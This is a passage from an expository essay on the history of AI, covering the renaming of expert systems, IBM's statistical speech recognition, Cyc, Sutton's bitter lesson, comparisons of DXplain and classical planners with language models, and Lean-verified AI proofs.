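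Agents have since returned, now built on language models. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen quote Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who predicted in December 2024 that the logic in business applications would move into AI agents. IBM's product instead lets agents consult its rule engine, so that a company's written policies still govern what the agents do.

### How techniques lose the name AI

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a technique AI once it works and is in common use. A programming book published by Packt credits the idea to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who defined intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet". Phillips reports that people in the expert-system industry had also remarked that if a program was successful, people would no longer call it AI.

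AI work has also been renamed because the field fell out of favor, not only because it succeeded. At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the John McDermott who wrote XCON) described a worst case in which AI funding vanished and everyone hurriedly renamed their research projects. Haigh, who recounts this in Communications of the ACM, thinks this is largely what happened. In companies, some AI groups carried on under other names, and rule automation became "business logic". Senator observes that after a bust, people applying for research money avoid the term AI and write "decision support" or "optimization" instead.

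These people changed the name because AI had a bad reputation, which is almost the opposite of the AI effect. Vendors of rule engines had the same problem. FICO, which sells Blaze Advisor, has a web page, *Isn't the business rules hype just a re-labeling...?*, responding to the charge that business rules are the expert-system "fiasco" under a new name. FICO answers that today's rules can work in small sets inside ordinary programs and run on standard computers. This fairly describes what changed, but it also confirms how much the two have in common. Some renaming is ordinary marketing. FICO's *Do You Recall When Business Rules Management Was All The Rage?* describes how the company later replaced "business" with "decision" in its description of Blaze Advisor, though neither word had anything to do with AI's reputation.

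Whatever the motive, renaming tends to lower the credit that earlier AI receives, because successful systems are renamed more often than failed ones. Northwest's cancelled SeatAdvisor is still described as an expert system in every account of it. The trade press reported Westfield's insurance system, which began on an expert-system shell, as a success for business rules. Anyone who judged expert systems by the projects that still carried the name would count SeatAdvisor but miss Westfield's system.

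The label "expert system" can also lead people to give AI research too much credit. Haigh writes that in the 1980s people used it for anything that automated a complex process with encoded rules. Companies would probably have written some of those programs without AI research.

### What the titles of papers show

Senator's counts offer a way to look for this renaming. From 1989 to 1996, the Innovative Applications of AI conference accepted only papers about systems in use. Senator counted how many titles contained "expert" and how many contained "knowledge":

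| Year | Papers | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

The share of titles containing "expert" barely changed, from 24 per cent over the first four years to 22 per cent over the last four. It varied widely from year to year, so comparing only 1989 (six of 30 titles, or 20 per cent) with 1995 (one of 17, or 6 per cent) gives the wrong impression. The share was 31 per cent in 1994 and 22 per cent in 1996. "Knowledge" fell from 22 to 15 per cent between the same four-year periods, but with so few papers, that could easily be chance.

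The change was clearer at the main AAAI conference, which was for research. According to Senator, the term "expert systems" disappeared from its titles during these years. Researchers seem to have given up the term while people who built applications were still using it.

Titles are also a poor guide to how the programs worked. Smith recalls that Herbert Schorr, who chaired the 1989 applications conference, wrote that nearly all the applications were expert systems. Yet at most 12 of the 30 titles contained either word, so a title without "expert" doesn't show that anyone was hiding anything. A better test would sort the programs by how they worked and then check what their authors called them. Smith's company took the first step for papers up to 2016 and found that expert systems were among the five most common techniques, although they were dominant only in the early years.

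### Was it ordinary programming all along?

Perhaps these techniques lost the AI label because they had never deserved it. A practitioner who worked in AI at the time recalls in *Business Rules* that expert systems were "essentially another programming technique". *New horizons in commercial and industrial AI*, an article in Communications of the ACM, likewise described much practical AI as "advanced computing rather than intelligence". If these descriptions are right, the AI label gave ordinary software too much credit in the 1980s.

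Riley's article on CLIPS gives the example of a device that has overheated if any two of its sensors give bad readings. Riley's C program compares every sensor with every other, which can take 10,000 comparisons for 100 sensors, and the programmer has to make the check run again whenever a reading changes. In CLIPS, one rule handles both the comparison and the rechecking: IF a sensor is bad AND a different sensor is bad, THEN the device has overheated. When sensor 4 goes bad, the CLIPS engine stores it as a partial match. If sensor 9 goes bad a minute later, the engine combines the two and the rule is ready to fire.

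The comparison overstates CLIPS's advantage, because a competent C programmer would keep a running count of bad sensors and raise the alarm when it reached two. Riley also concedes that rule-based programs generally run more slowly. But in C, each new rule of this kind would need its own count or table, which the programmer would have to keep up to date. With several hundred rules, that would amount to writing part of an inference engine by hand. An engine that can match any set of rules against changing facts was a real addition to ordinary programming, and it came from AI research.

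The objection is stronger against the way many companies use these engines. A developer at Westfield told ADTmag that a new rule needed very little testing as long as it didn't depend on another rule. Keeping rules independent avoids the trouble XCON's maintainers had, but it gives up chaining, and ordinary programs can handle a list of independent checks. Customers still benefit from keeping the list where people can find and change it, but that is a modest legacy compared with what the vendors of the 1980s promised.

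Examining the rule sets that companies use would show whether customers more often rely on something expert systems contributed or do ordinary programming with a convenient editor. Someone could count the rules that depend on another rule's conclusion, then replace the engine with code that runs every rule once in a fixed order. If the results often changed, the customers were relying on what expert systems contributed. Another test would be to give two teams the same policies and the same year of changes, one with a rule engine and the other with conventional code, and compare their hours and errors. The companies in ADTmag's article reported savings but had no such comparison. For databases and firewalls, early design documents could show whether the developers borrowed from AI or arrived at similar rules independently.

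The same standard should apply to failures. If Westfield's system counts as ordinary programming because it worked, then SeatAdvisor was an ordinary software project too, and its cancellation is not evidence against AI.

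## Why systems trained on data overtook hand-written knowledge

Hand-written rules stayed useful in business-rule engines, but hardly anyone now builds a speech recogniser or a translation program from them. Researchers spent years writing knowledge into programs for these tasks before programs trained on examples did better. This is the strongest argument that symbolic AI was not underrated, and the evidence for it begins with work at IBM in the 1970s.

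### Counting words instead of writing a grammar

IBM took up speech recognition because it worried that computers would soon be fast enough for customers to stop buying better ones. Somebody suggested that recognising speech would need a great deal of computing. Frederick Jelinek, who took over the new speech group in 1972, tells the story in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009).

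Most AI researchers of the time thought that a program had to understand a sentence before it could transcribe it reliably. "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" look alike but have different grammar, and telling them apart seemed to require knowledge of fruit flies. Haigh remarks in Communications of the ACM that if this view had been right, usable speech recognition would still not exist, because efforts to write down background knowledge systematically have failed.

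Jelinek had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, and treated speech as a message that arrives with noise. The speaker chooses some words W, and the program receives a sound A. It then looks for the words that make this product as large as possible:

P(A | W) × P(W).

The first factor is the probability of the sound if the speaker said those words, which IBM's group estimated from recordings of each speaker. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words. Stan Petrick, a linguist on the team, promised to "just make a little grammar" to estimate it but never did. The group instead counted three-word sequences in a large collection of text.

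Pairs of words are enough to show how this works. Suppose the program must choose between "we will accept the offer" and "we will except the offer", which sound almost the same. A million words of business letters might give these counts:

| | accept | except |
|---|---|---|
| Times the word occurs | 100 | 200 |
| Times it follows "will", which occurs 4,000 times | 20 | 0 |
| Share of occurrences followed by "the" | 30% | 30% |

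"Accept" follows "will" in 20 of 4,000 cases, a frequency of 0.005. The frequency for "except" is zero, which is a problem, because the program could then never output a pair of words missing from its text, however clearly the speaker said it. IBM's solution was smoothing, which mixes the frequency of the pair with the frequency of the single word. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the results are:

- accept: 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00451
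- except: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.00002

The other words in the sentence are equally likely either way, so "accept" is about 225 times as probable as "except". Even if the recording fits "except" twice as well, "accept" is still more than 100 times as probable, and the program works this out without being told what a verb is.

IBM's 1984 system had a vocabulary of 5,000 words. *Real-Time, Isolated-Word, Speech Recognition System for Dictation Transcription* (1984) reports that in tests with five speakers it typically got more than 94 per cent of words right, not counting words outside the vocabulary. That is up to a dozen mistakes in a 200-word letter. Users had to pause after every word, and IBM had to train the system separately for each of them. Haigh's figure of a whole night for each sentence probably belongs to an earlier version, since the 1984 paper describes the system as running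 in real time, and Jelinek recalls promising IBM's managers essentially that speed by 1984 and delivering it. *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer* (Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues, 1987) describes a later real-time version with a 20,000-word vocabulary, built around a personal computer with added signal processors.

The group saw its method as an alternative to expert systems. *Speech Recognition by Statistical Methods*, another IBM paper on the 5,000-word system, contrasts the two and says that all the system's parameters came directly from data. Jelinek is famous for joking that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. But the recogniser relied on a pronunciation dictionary that broke each word into its sounds, and the group was "sure" that grammar would eventually beat counting. In 1987 it paid the University of Lancaster to mark the grammatical structure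 of English sentences by hand. Jelinek wanted quantity above all, and he preferred intelligent native speakers to linguists because he thought their mistakes would cancel out. So people still supplied knowledge about language, but increasingly as examples for a program to learn from.

### From designed features to learned ones

The one-unit fraud network described earlier learned its weights, but a person had decided that an input should be whether a payment was more than five times the usual amount. An input like this to a learning program is called a feature. Deep learning's main addition was to learn the features as well as the weights.

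Image recognition shows the difference. An edge detector can consist of just three numbers, −1, 0 and 1. Given a row of pixels with brightness 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, it multiplies the first three pixels by −1, 0 and 1 respectively and adds the results, then moves one pixel to the right and repeats. The totals are 0, 80 and 80, and the large values show where dark meets light. For decades engineers designed such measurements by hand, usually far more elaborate ones, and trained only the last step, which turned the measurements into a label such as "dog". A convolutional network also slides small groups of numbers across the image, but it learns them in training, as the fraud network learned its weights. Later layers do the same with the output of earlier ones, so they can come to respond to corners, fur or wheels without anyone describing them.

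AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was of this type. It learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs and beat programs whose specialised algorithms people had refined for years. Something similar had already happened in speech recognition. Haigh repeats the journalist Cade Metz's account of a 2009 summer project at Microsoft, in which Geoffrey Hinton and two students took a few months to match a recogniser that the company had worked on for more than a decade. Commercial recognisers were already statistical by then, but people still designed parts of them, and learned features were now competing with those parts. As of late 2026, networks trained on text and other data write much of the software at leading AI companies and have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

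### Cyc and the missing common sense

Speech and images may have been poorly suited to hand-written rules, since people can't explain how they recognise a face. Cyc, by contrast, tested hand-written knowledge on facts that people can easily put into words.

Douglas Lenat thought every expert system would make mistakes like MYCIN's about the male patient's amniotic fluid as long as its builders started from scratch. He wanted to write down common sense once so that all later programs could share it, and told the Computer History Museum meeting that this might make each new expert system ten or even a hundred times cheaper to build.

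In 1983 Lenat asked several well-known researchers to estimate how many rules the project would need. Allen Newell started from how long people take to commit a concept to memory, Marvin Minsky from the number of words in a dictionary, and Alan Kay from encyclopedia articles. All three estimates came to about a million rules, which seemed possible to write in under ten years. Lenat later said the estimates were all too low by a factor of ten, and that the project might never have started if he had known. The project began in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that American companies had set up in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project.

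Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples of what the staff typed in. You have to be awake to eat. Half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Books rarely contain such statements, because their authors assume that every reader knows them. The staff wrote them in a formal logic, and an inference engine combined them. Two rules, based on an example Lenat gave at the museum's meeting, show how:

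- IF a person is wearing a garment, THEN the person probably owns it.
- IF a person owns a thing, THEN the person owns its parts.

Given that Ana is wearing a shirt and that the shirt has a button, Cyc can infer that Ana probably owns the button.

The first rule is wrong for an actor in costume. Cyc dealt with exceptions by assigning every statement to one or more contexts, such as a wedding, an office or a fictional world with vampires, and statements in different contexts could contradict each other. Haigh thinks Cyc fell short partly because a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible. But Lenat had long since given up on overall consistency, and compared Cyc to people who know that the Earth is round but live as if it were flat. Cyc's developers used certainty factors at first, but dropped them because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules,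 and the numbers interfered with each other. Cyc instead treated most statements as true by default and weighed the arguments for and against a conclusion.

By 1995 Cyc contained about a million statements about 100,000 concepts. In 2018 Lenat said it had about 25 million rules and 1.5 million terms. He thought, with good reason, that such counts meant little. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and one general statement that people in one occupation are rarely in another replaced a million statements like "surgeons are rarely masons".

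### What Cyc could do, and what it cost

A prototype of Cyc from the 1990s searched databases for violations of common sense, such as employees recorded as hired before they were born. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Cyc later helped to find patients for medical studies and spotted a possible case of insider dealing. It inferred that two people knew each other from an organisational chart showing that they had sat next to each other several years earlier, a connection that a keyword search would have missed. Few AI vendors of the 1980s lasted as long as Cycorp, which took over the project at the end of 1994. By 2018 it had 65 employees and was supported entirely by income from large companies that used the technology.

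But common-sense knowledge did not remove the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Cycorp's staff still interviewed each customer's experts and read its documents, and Lenat said a new customer usually needed 6 to 18 months of customisation and development. Later applications for the same customer went much faster.

Haigh's Communications of the ACM column on the 1980s boom says that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, but those figures almost certainly describe the whole consortium. Lenat told the Computer History Museum meeting that Cyc received $40 million to $50 million in total during its ten years at MCC, and had cost about $200 million by 2018. He put MCC's entire budget at $40 million to $50 million a year, and its staff at 450 at one point. The National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) gives a similar budget, about $55 million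 a year, and lists projects in superconductivity, manufacturing and computer-aided design as well as AI. Ten years at that rate comes to about $500 million. Lenat's article says that Cyc had taken a "person-century" of work since 1984, which is about nine people at a time. The National Academies report that nearly all of MCC's funds were private, although Haigh describes it as government-sponsored.

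Cyc was a long project of moderate size, on which Lenat's backers and customers spent about $6 million a year on average. Its result therefore comes from a less lavish test of hand-written knowledge than a $500 million project with 400 researchers would have been.

### Verdicts on Cyc since Lenat's death

After Lenat died in August 2023, Stephen Wolfram, whose company sells its own system for computing with knowledge, agreed with him in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world. But in *Logic, Math and AI*, Wolfram calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that, if nothing else, showed that logic alone is not enough to represent the world. He also admits that he never managed to use Cyc. Yuxi Liu is harsher in a history of the project quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), saying that Cyc failed,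 after 2,000 person-years and about 30 million statements, because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

Lenat disagreed. Shortly before his death, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in a paper that language models should be combined with systems like Cyc, whose reasoning people can check step by step.

Liu's verdict is fair by the standard Lenat set himself. Lenat expected that, from the mid-1990s, Cyc would have enough hand-written statements to gather more knowledge through machine learning and by understanding text. But twenty years later, Cycorp's staff were still interviewing experts.

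Language models also now routinely resolve ambiguities that Lenat said in 1995 could not be settled by statistics. They learned to do so from text, with no hand-written facts about the subject. One of his examples was "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", where "they" means the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Lenat wrote that such questions were trivial for a program with a few facts about police and demonstrators. He was right about the statistical methods of the time. A program that counts three-word sequences processes "because they feared" without taking the earlier word "police" into account.

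After more than thirty years, Cyc is the best available evidence on whether people can write down enough common sense by hand, and its failure suggests that they can't. But Cyc was only one design by one team, and Cycorp kept much of it private and published few test results, so its failure doesn't prove that nobody could have done better.

### The bitter lesson and two replies

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* attributes such defeats to researchers' short time horizon. They usually work as if their computers will stay the same, and if that were true, adding human knowledge would be the main way to improve a program. But computing becomes much cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, which favours the general methods Sutton recommends.

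Cyc's cost per statement seems to have fallen much more slowly than the price of computing. In its first decade, Cyc cost roughly $45 for each of its million statements. Over the next 24 years, Cycorp took in about $150 million and added about 24 million rules, or about $6 per rule. That is about a seventh of the earlier cost, though the two counts may not measure the same thing. If the price of computing halves every two years, a rough version of the historical trend, it falls by a factor of about 4,000 over 24 years. Faster machines helped Cyc reason but did little to help people decide what to enter.

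Sutton's history of speech recognition is too simple, however. He says statistical methods won a DARPA competition in the 1970s. Jelinek agrees that Dragon, a statistical system from Carnegie Mellon, was clearly the best, but he was hardly neutral, since he later hired its two builders. Histories of the competition usually credit Harpy, which relied on hand-made knowledge of pronunciation and grammar, with meeting DARPA's targets. Statistical methods did win in speech recognition, but not until the 1980s.

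The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that learning systems also depend on human ingenuity, which Sutton leaves out. A convolutional network can recognise a dog in any part of a picture because its designers made it apply the same small sets of numbers everywhere. People also have to choose a suitable network for each kind of problem and label the training data. Brooks added that a fair comparison would count all the costs, including electricity.

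Brooks is right that people didn't disappear from the process, as IBM's pronunciation dictionary and the Lancaster sentences show. But what people build into a learning system can be used far more widely than a hand-written rule. The same sliding numbers work for dogs, handwritten digits and X-rays, while MYCIN's rule 545 was useful only for meningitis. Sutton's lesson is therefore more convincing as a claim about what kind of knowledge to build in than as a claim that building in knowledge is a mistake.

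Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, raised a different objection in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). The title refers to cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had most of the necessary ideas by the end of the 1980s, but training a network takes huge numbers of simple multiplications, which the processors of the time did mostly one after another. Graphics processors, developed largely for video games, do thousands at once. AlexNet ran on two of them. Programming languages mattered too, because the AI languages Lisp and Prolog were designed for manipulating symbols.

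If Hooker is right, symbolic AI was lucky in the 1980s, when it had its own languages and even its own computers, and neural networks were lucky after 2010. That makes the early popularity of expert systems weaker evidence of their merit. Hardware explains less of their later decline, because symbolic programs gained from every improvement in ordinary processors for forty years, including the ones that made Lisp machines obsolete. A shortage of suitable hardware can explain why neural networks took so long to succeed, but better hardware would not have removed the need to write Cyc's rules by hand.

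### Could researchers in the 1980s have chosen otherwise?

Researchers in speech and translation could have trained systems on data in the 1980s, because IBM did. IBM had advantages that a university lacked, including powerful computers and 100 million words of legal documents, which it had put into machine-readable form while defending itself in an antitrust case. But other researchers' opinions were also an obstacle. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM began work on translation in 1987, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which existed in both English and French. When the group submitted its first results to a leading conference in 1988, a reviewer replied that researchers had recognised the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950, and that "the crude force of computers is not science". By about 1992, statistical methods had entered the mainstream of language research.

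Researchers could also have organised shared data earlier. In 1987 Jelinek asked DARPA for a large public collection of American text, and his request led to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which still supplies researchers with such collections. If the agency had spent a small part of its Strategic Computing money on such a collection in 1983, more groups could have tried IBM's methods several years sooner.

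AlexNet, which recognised objects in photographs, needed more computing power and data than were available in the 1980s. It trained for five or six days on two graphics processors with a combined peak speed of about 3 trillion operations a second. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985, had a peak of about 1.9 billion, so the same training would have taken it about 25 years. The photographs came from the web, which didn't exist in 1985, and online workers had labelled them. Bell Labs could train networks on handwritten digits in the 1980s because there are only ten digits and the US Postal Service supplied examples.

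Expert systems were given jobs that had few usable examples to learn from. The MYCIN team couldn't have trained a program on thousands of meningitis cases, because the hospital's records were not in a form it could use, and even specialists disagreed about the right treatment. DEC did have past orders, but its products kept changing. A program that learned from those orders would have had no examples of a new disk drive until customers bought it, whereas XCON's maintainers could write a rule for the drive before it shipped.

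## How knowledge-based systems compare with recent AI models

Language models avoid the shortage of medical examples that the MYCIN team faced because they learn from general text, which includes a great deal about diseases. Researchers can now give a diagnostic program from the 1980s and a language model the same patient cases and compare their answers.

### DXplain against GPT-4 and Gemini

Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital began work on DXplain in 1984 and still maintain it. The program holds profiles of more than 2,680 diseases and over 6,100 findings, with data on how strongly each finding counts for or against a disease. A user enters a patient's findings, and DXplain ranks the diseases that would explain them. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini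 1.5.

The researchers used 36 difficult cases based on real patients. Three academic medical centres had written them up more than 20 years earlier and, as far as the researchers could tell, nobody had published them. The language models had therefore probably not seen the answers in training.

DXplain cannot read a case report, so six physicians from outside the DXplain team marked the findings in the reports, three to each case. Two members of the team, who did not know the diagnoses, then translated every finding that at least two physicians had marked into DXplain's vocabulary. The language models were given the text of each case and asked for at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. For each case, a program earned 5 points if the correct diagnosis was among its first five, 4 if it was sixth to tenth, and so on down to 1 for places 21 to 25. The maximum across all cases was 180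 points.

| Program | In top 25, with laboratory results | In top 5, with laboratory results | Points, with laboratory results | In top 25, without laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain, all findings | 26 (72%) | 14 (39%) | 105 | 20 (56%) |
| DXplain, only findings the physicians thought relevant | 23 (64%) | 14 (39%) | 95 | 18 (50%) |
| GPT-4 | 23 (64%) | 13 (36%) | 91 | 15 (42%) |
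| Gemini 1.5 | 21 (58%) | 8 (22%) | 85 | 14 (39%) |

DXplain was ahead or level on every measure, but its best result beat GPT-4's by only three patients, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The hospital group's press release was nevertheless titled *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*.

The details of the test may also have mattered more than the choice of program. Feldman and colleagues mention a separate study in which GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis among its first six for 61 per cent of the same 36 cases, which would have put it well ahead of DXplain. In their own test, GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis among its first five for only 36 per cent of cases. One extra place on the list is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two studies probably differed in how they worded the request or judged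 a match.

The language models read prose directly, but someone had to translate it into DXplain's vocabulary. This translation lost information, because DXplain records laboratory values only in relative terms such as "high" or "normal". DXplain did not need physicians to pick out the important findings, since it did best when it received all of them.

DXplain's makers ran the study themselves, which is a source of bias. They hid the diagnoses from the people who entered the findings and used cases that had played no part in building the program. These precautions limit the bias but don't remove it. The study also tested a version from 2024, so the result is evidence of what hand-written medical knowledge can do after four decades of updates, and much weaker evidence about the program of 1984.

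DXplain failed to list the correct diagnosis in nine of the 36 cases, and its mistakes show the kind of upkeep it needs. In one case, the patient had a tear in the wall of the aorta and three weeks of chest pain, and the program counted the long duration too heavily against that disease. In another, a disease profile lacked a relevant antibody finding. A maintainer can find and correct such an entry, but nobody can edit how GPT-4 weighs one symptom in the same way. At least one of the language models listed the correct diagnosis in six of the nine cases, so the three programs together found 33 of the 36. Some of that gain comes from having three long lists instead of one.

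### Later models and harder questions

Both language models are now old. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 published teaching cases. They released each case in stages and asked the models for possible diagnoses, tests, a final diagnosis and treatment. On a combined score from 0 to 1, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 0.64 and Grok 4, the best model, got 0.78. GPT-4o, a successor to the model compared with DXplain, was in the lowest-scoring group.

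Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* stresses that the models failed more than 80 per cent of the time when asked early on for a list of possible diagnoses, although they gave a correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time. Much of that failure rate comes from the scoring, which counted an answer as a failure unless the model selected every correct option and no incorrect one. If a model judged each of ten options correctly 85 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right in only 0.85^10, or about 20 per cent, of cases. DXplain had only to include one correct diagnosis among 25, so the two failure rates are hardly comparable.

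Rao and colleagues also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered the scores. But the cases were public, and the models may have seen them in training. The study included no knowledge-based program.

Other studies suggest that the improvement has been uneven. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* tested models on 104 complex cases. Given basic laboratory and imaging results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the main diagnosis in 55.9 per cent of them, only two percentage points more than GPT-4. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* tested models on prenatal diagnosis. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got perfect scores on matching questions, but on questions about patients even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician.

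DXplain's lead over GPT-4 was so small that a current model would probably overtake it, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison. It would also be useful to test whether either kind of program helps doctors. The study that first used the 36 cases tested this in 1999 with two older diagnostic programs. It found that doctors' lists of diagnoses improved after they consulted one, and that medical students' lists improved most.

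### Planning programs against language models

Planning offers a cleaner comparison because a computer can check the answers. A planning task lists objects, a starting situation, a goal and the actions allowed. In a delivery task, for example, a truck can drive from one city to another only if it is in the first city and a road connects the two. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

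Classical planners are symbolic programs that search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. To avoid trying every sequence, they estimate how far each situation is from the goal, often by solving an easier version of the problem. A common simplification is to assume that actions never undo anything, so a truck that drives from Paris to London counts as being in both cities. Unlike XCON, a classical planner contains no specialists' rules about any subject. People write a description of each task, and the same search program works on all of them.

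Several influential studies had concluded that language models could not plan reliably. In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) still found nine models strong but inconsistent compared with the well-known planner Fast Downward. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) soon reached a different conclusion. It used 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some involved hundreds of blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each planner had 30 minutes per task. The language models received the same formal descriptions, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, and could not use other software.

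In a second round, the researchers replaced every name, including "drive" and "truck", with a meaningless random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

| Program | Tasks solved, out of 360 | Tasks solved with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
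| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any single planner when the names in the tasks were meaningful, and nearly as many as the best planner when they were meaningless. Some of the second result may come from memory, because the model's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than it had with meaningful names.

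The totals don't show how much the results varied by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while the best planner solved 31. Gemini solved only 16 of the tasks about planetary rovers, compared with 34 for the best planner, and 36 of the tasks about passengers in a lift, compared with 45. The best planner scores in each domain add up to 253, so running all three planners on every task would have solved at least 253 tasks, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. This would also have needed little computing power. Corrêa and colleagues point out that these planners run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Classical planners are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

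*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports a more lopsided result. GPT-5.2 solved all 96 tasks in two domains, while the planners OPTIC and Fast Downward solved 53 and 20. But the researchers deliberately chose tasks that were hard for classical planners and allowed only five minutes for each. Corrêa and colleagues' test is fairer. It shows that language models caught up with one of symbolic AI's strongest methods within about three years, but not that the method was poor. Sutton's bitter lesson even counts search among the methods that win.

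### A model proposes and a program checks

Corrêa and colleagues checked each of the language models' plans with VAL, a program that starts from the initial situation and simulates the plan one action at a time. Suppose a package is in Paris and a model proposes "drive to London, unload the package". VAL rejects the plan because the package is not in the truck when it reaches London. Checking a plan takes a single pass through its actions, even though finding one may require a search through millions of possibilities.

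This division of labour is useful because a model that is often wrong can still be valuable if something reliable catches its errors. The user can discard each failure and ask for another attempt. This now matters most in mathematics, where the tool that catches errors is usually Lean, a proof checker that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

A Lean proof is a kind of computer program. In most programming languages, a function meant to return a number will fail a check if it returns a word. Lean applies the same idea to logic by treating every mathematical statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even is a program that takes the facts a = 2m and b = 2n and returns a number k with a + b = 2k. The proof passes with k = m + n, once the algebra is justified, but not with k = m. A small part of Lean called the kernel does this final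 check.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs, with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP. This conjecture of Leslie Valiant's from the late 1970s concerns two quantities that one can compute from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a, b* and *c, d*, they are:

- determinant: ad − bc
- permanent: ad + bc

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of a vast number of products, and only the signs differ. The determinant can be computed quickly, but the best known method for the permanent of an n × n table takes roughly 2^n steps. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) of them, for some constant c. This bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, since a polynomial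 such as n^5 equals exp(5 log n). OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but enough to settle the conjecture.

According to the Chinese newspaper report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), an internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof that VP≠VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. Anthropic's Lean version is 73,000 lines long and OpenAI's is 440,000, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026).

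### What a Lean certificate covers

Lean's main contribution is to let people trust a proof without reading it. Few people could read 73,000 lines of formal proof, and nobody will read the 17.4 million lines that accompany the AI proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) observes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that several AI results without a Lean certificate had needed a retraction by then, but none with a certificate had.

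A checker can also help to find proofs. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by trial and error, using Lean to check each attempt, and solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In the VP ≠ VNP work, however, the model came up with the idea, and the Lean version seems to have served mainly to confirm it. Mathematicians can also verify a proof without a checker. In the same week, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for a classic problem about networks. They credited the main ideas to an AI model and carefully verified the argument themselves.

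Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because no proof of a false statement would pass. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *a* to be less than zero, no natural number would qualify, and Lean would accept a worthless proof.

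Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. Checking a formal statement can also take a lot of work. For example, the statement of one huge theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

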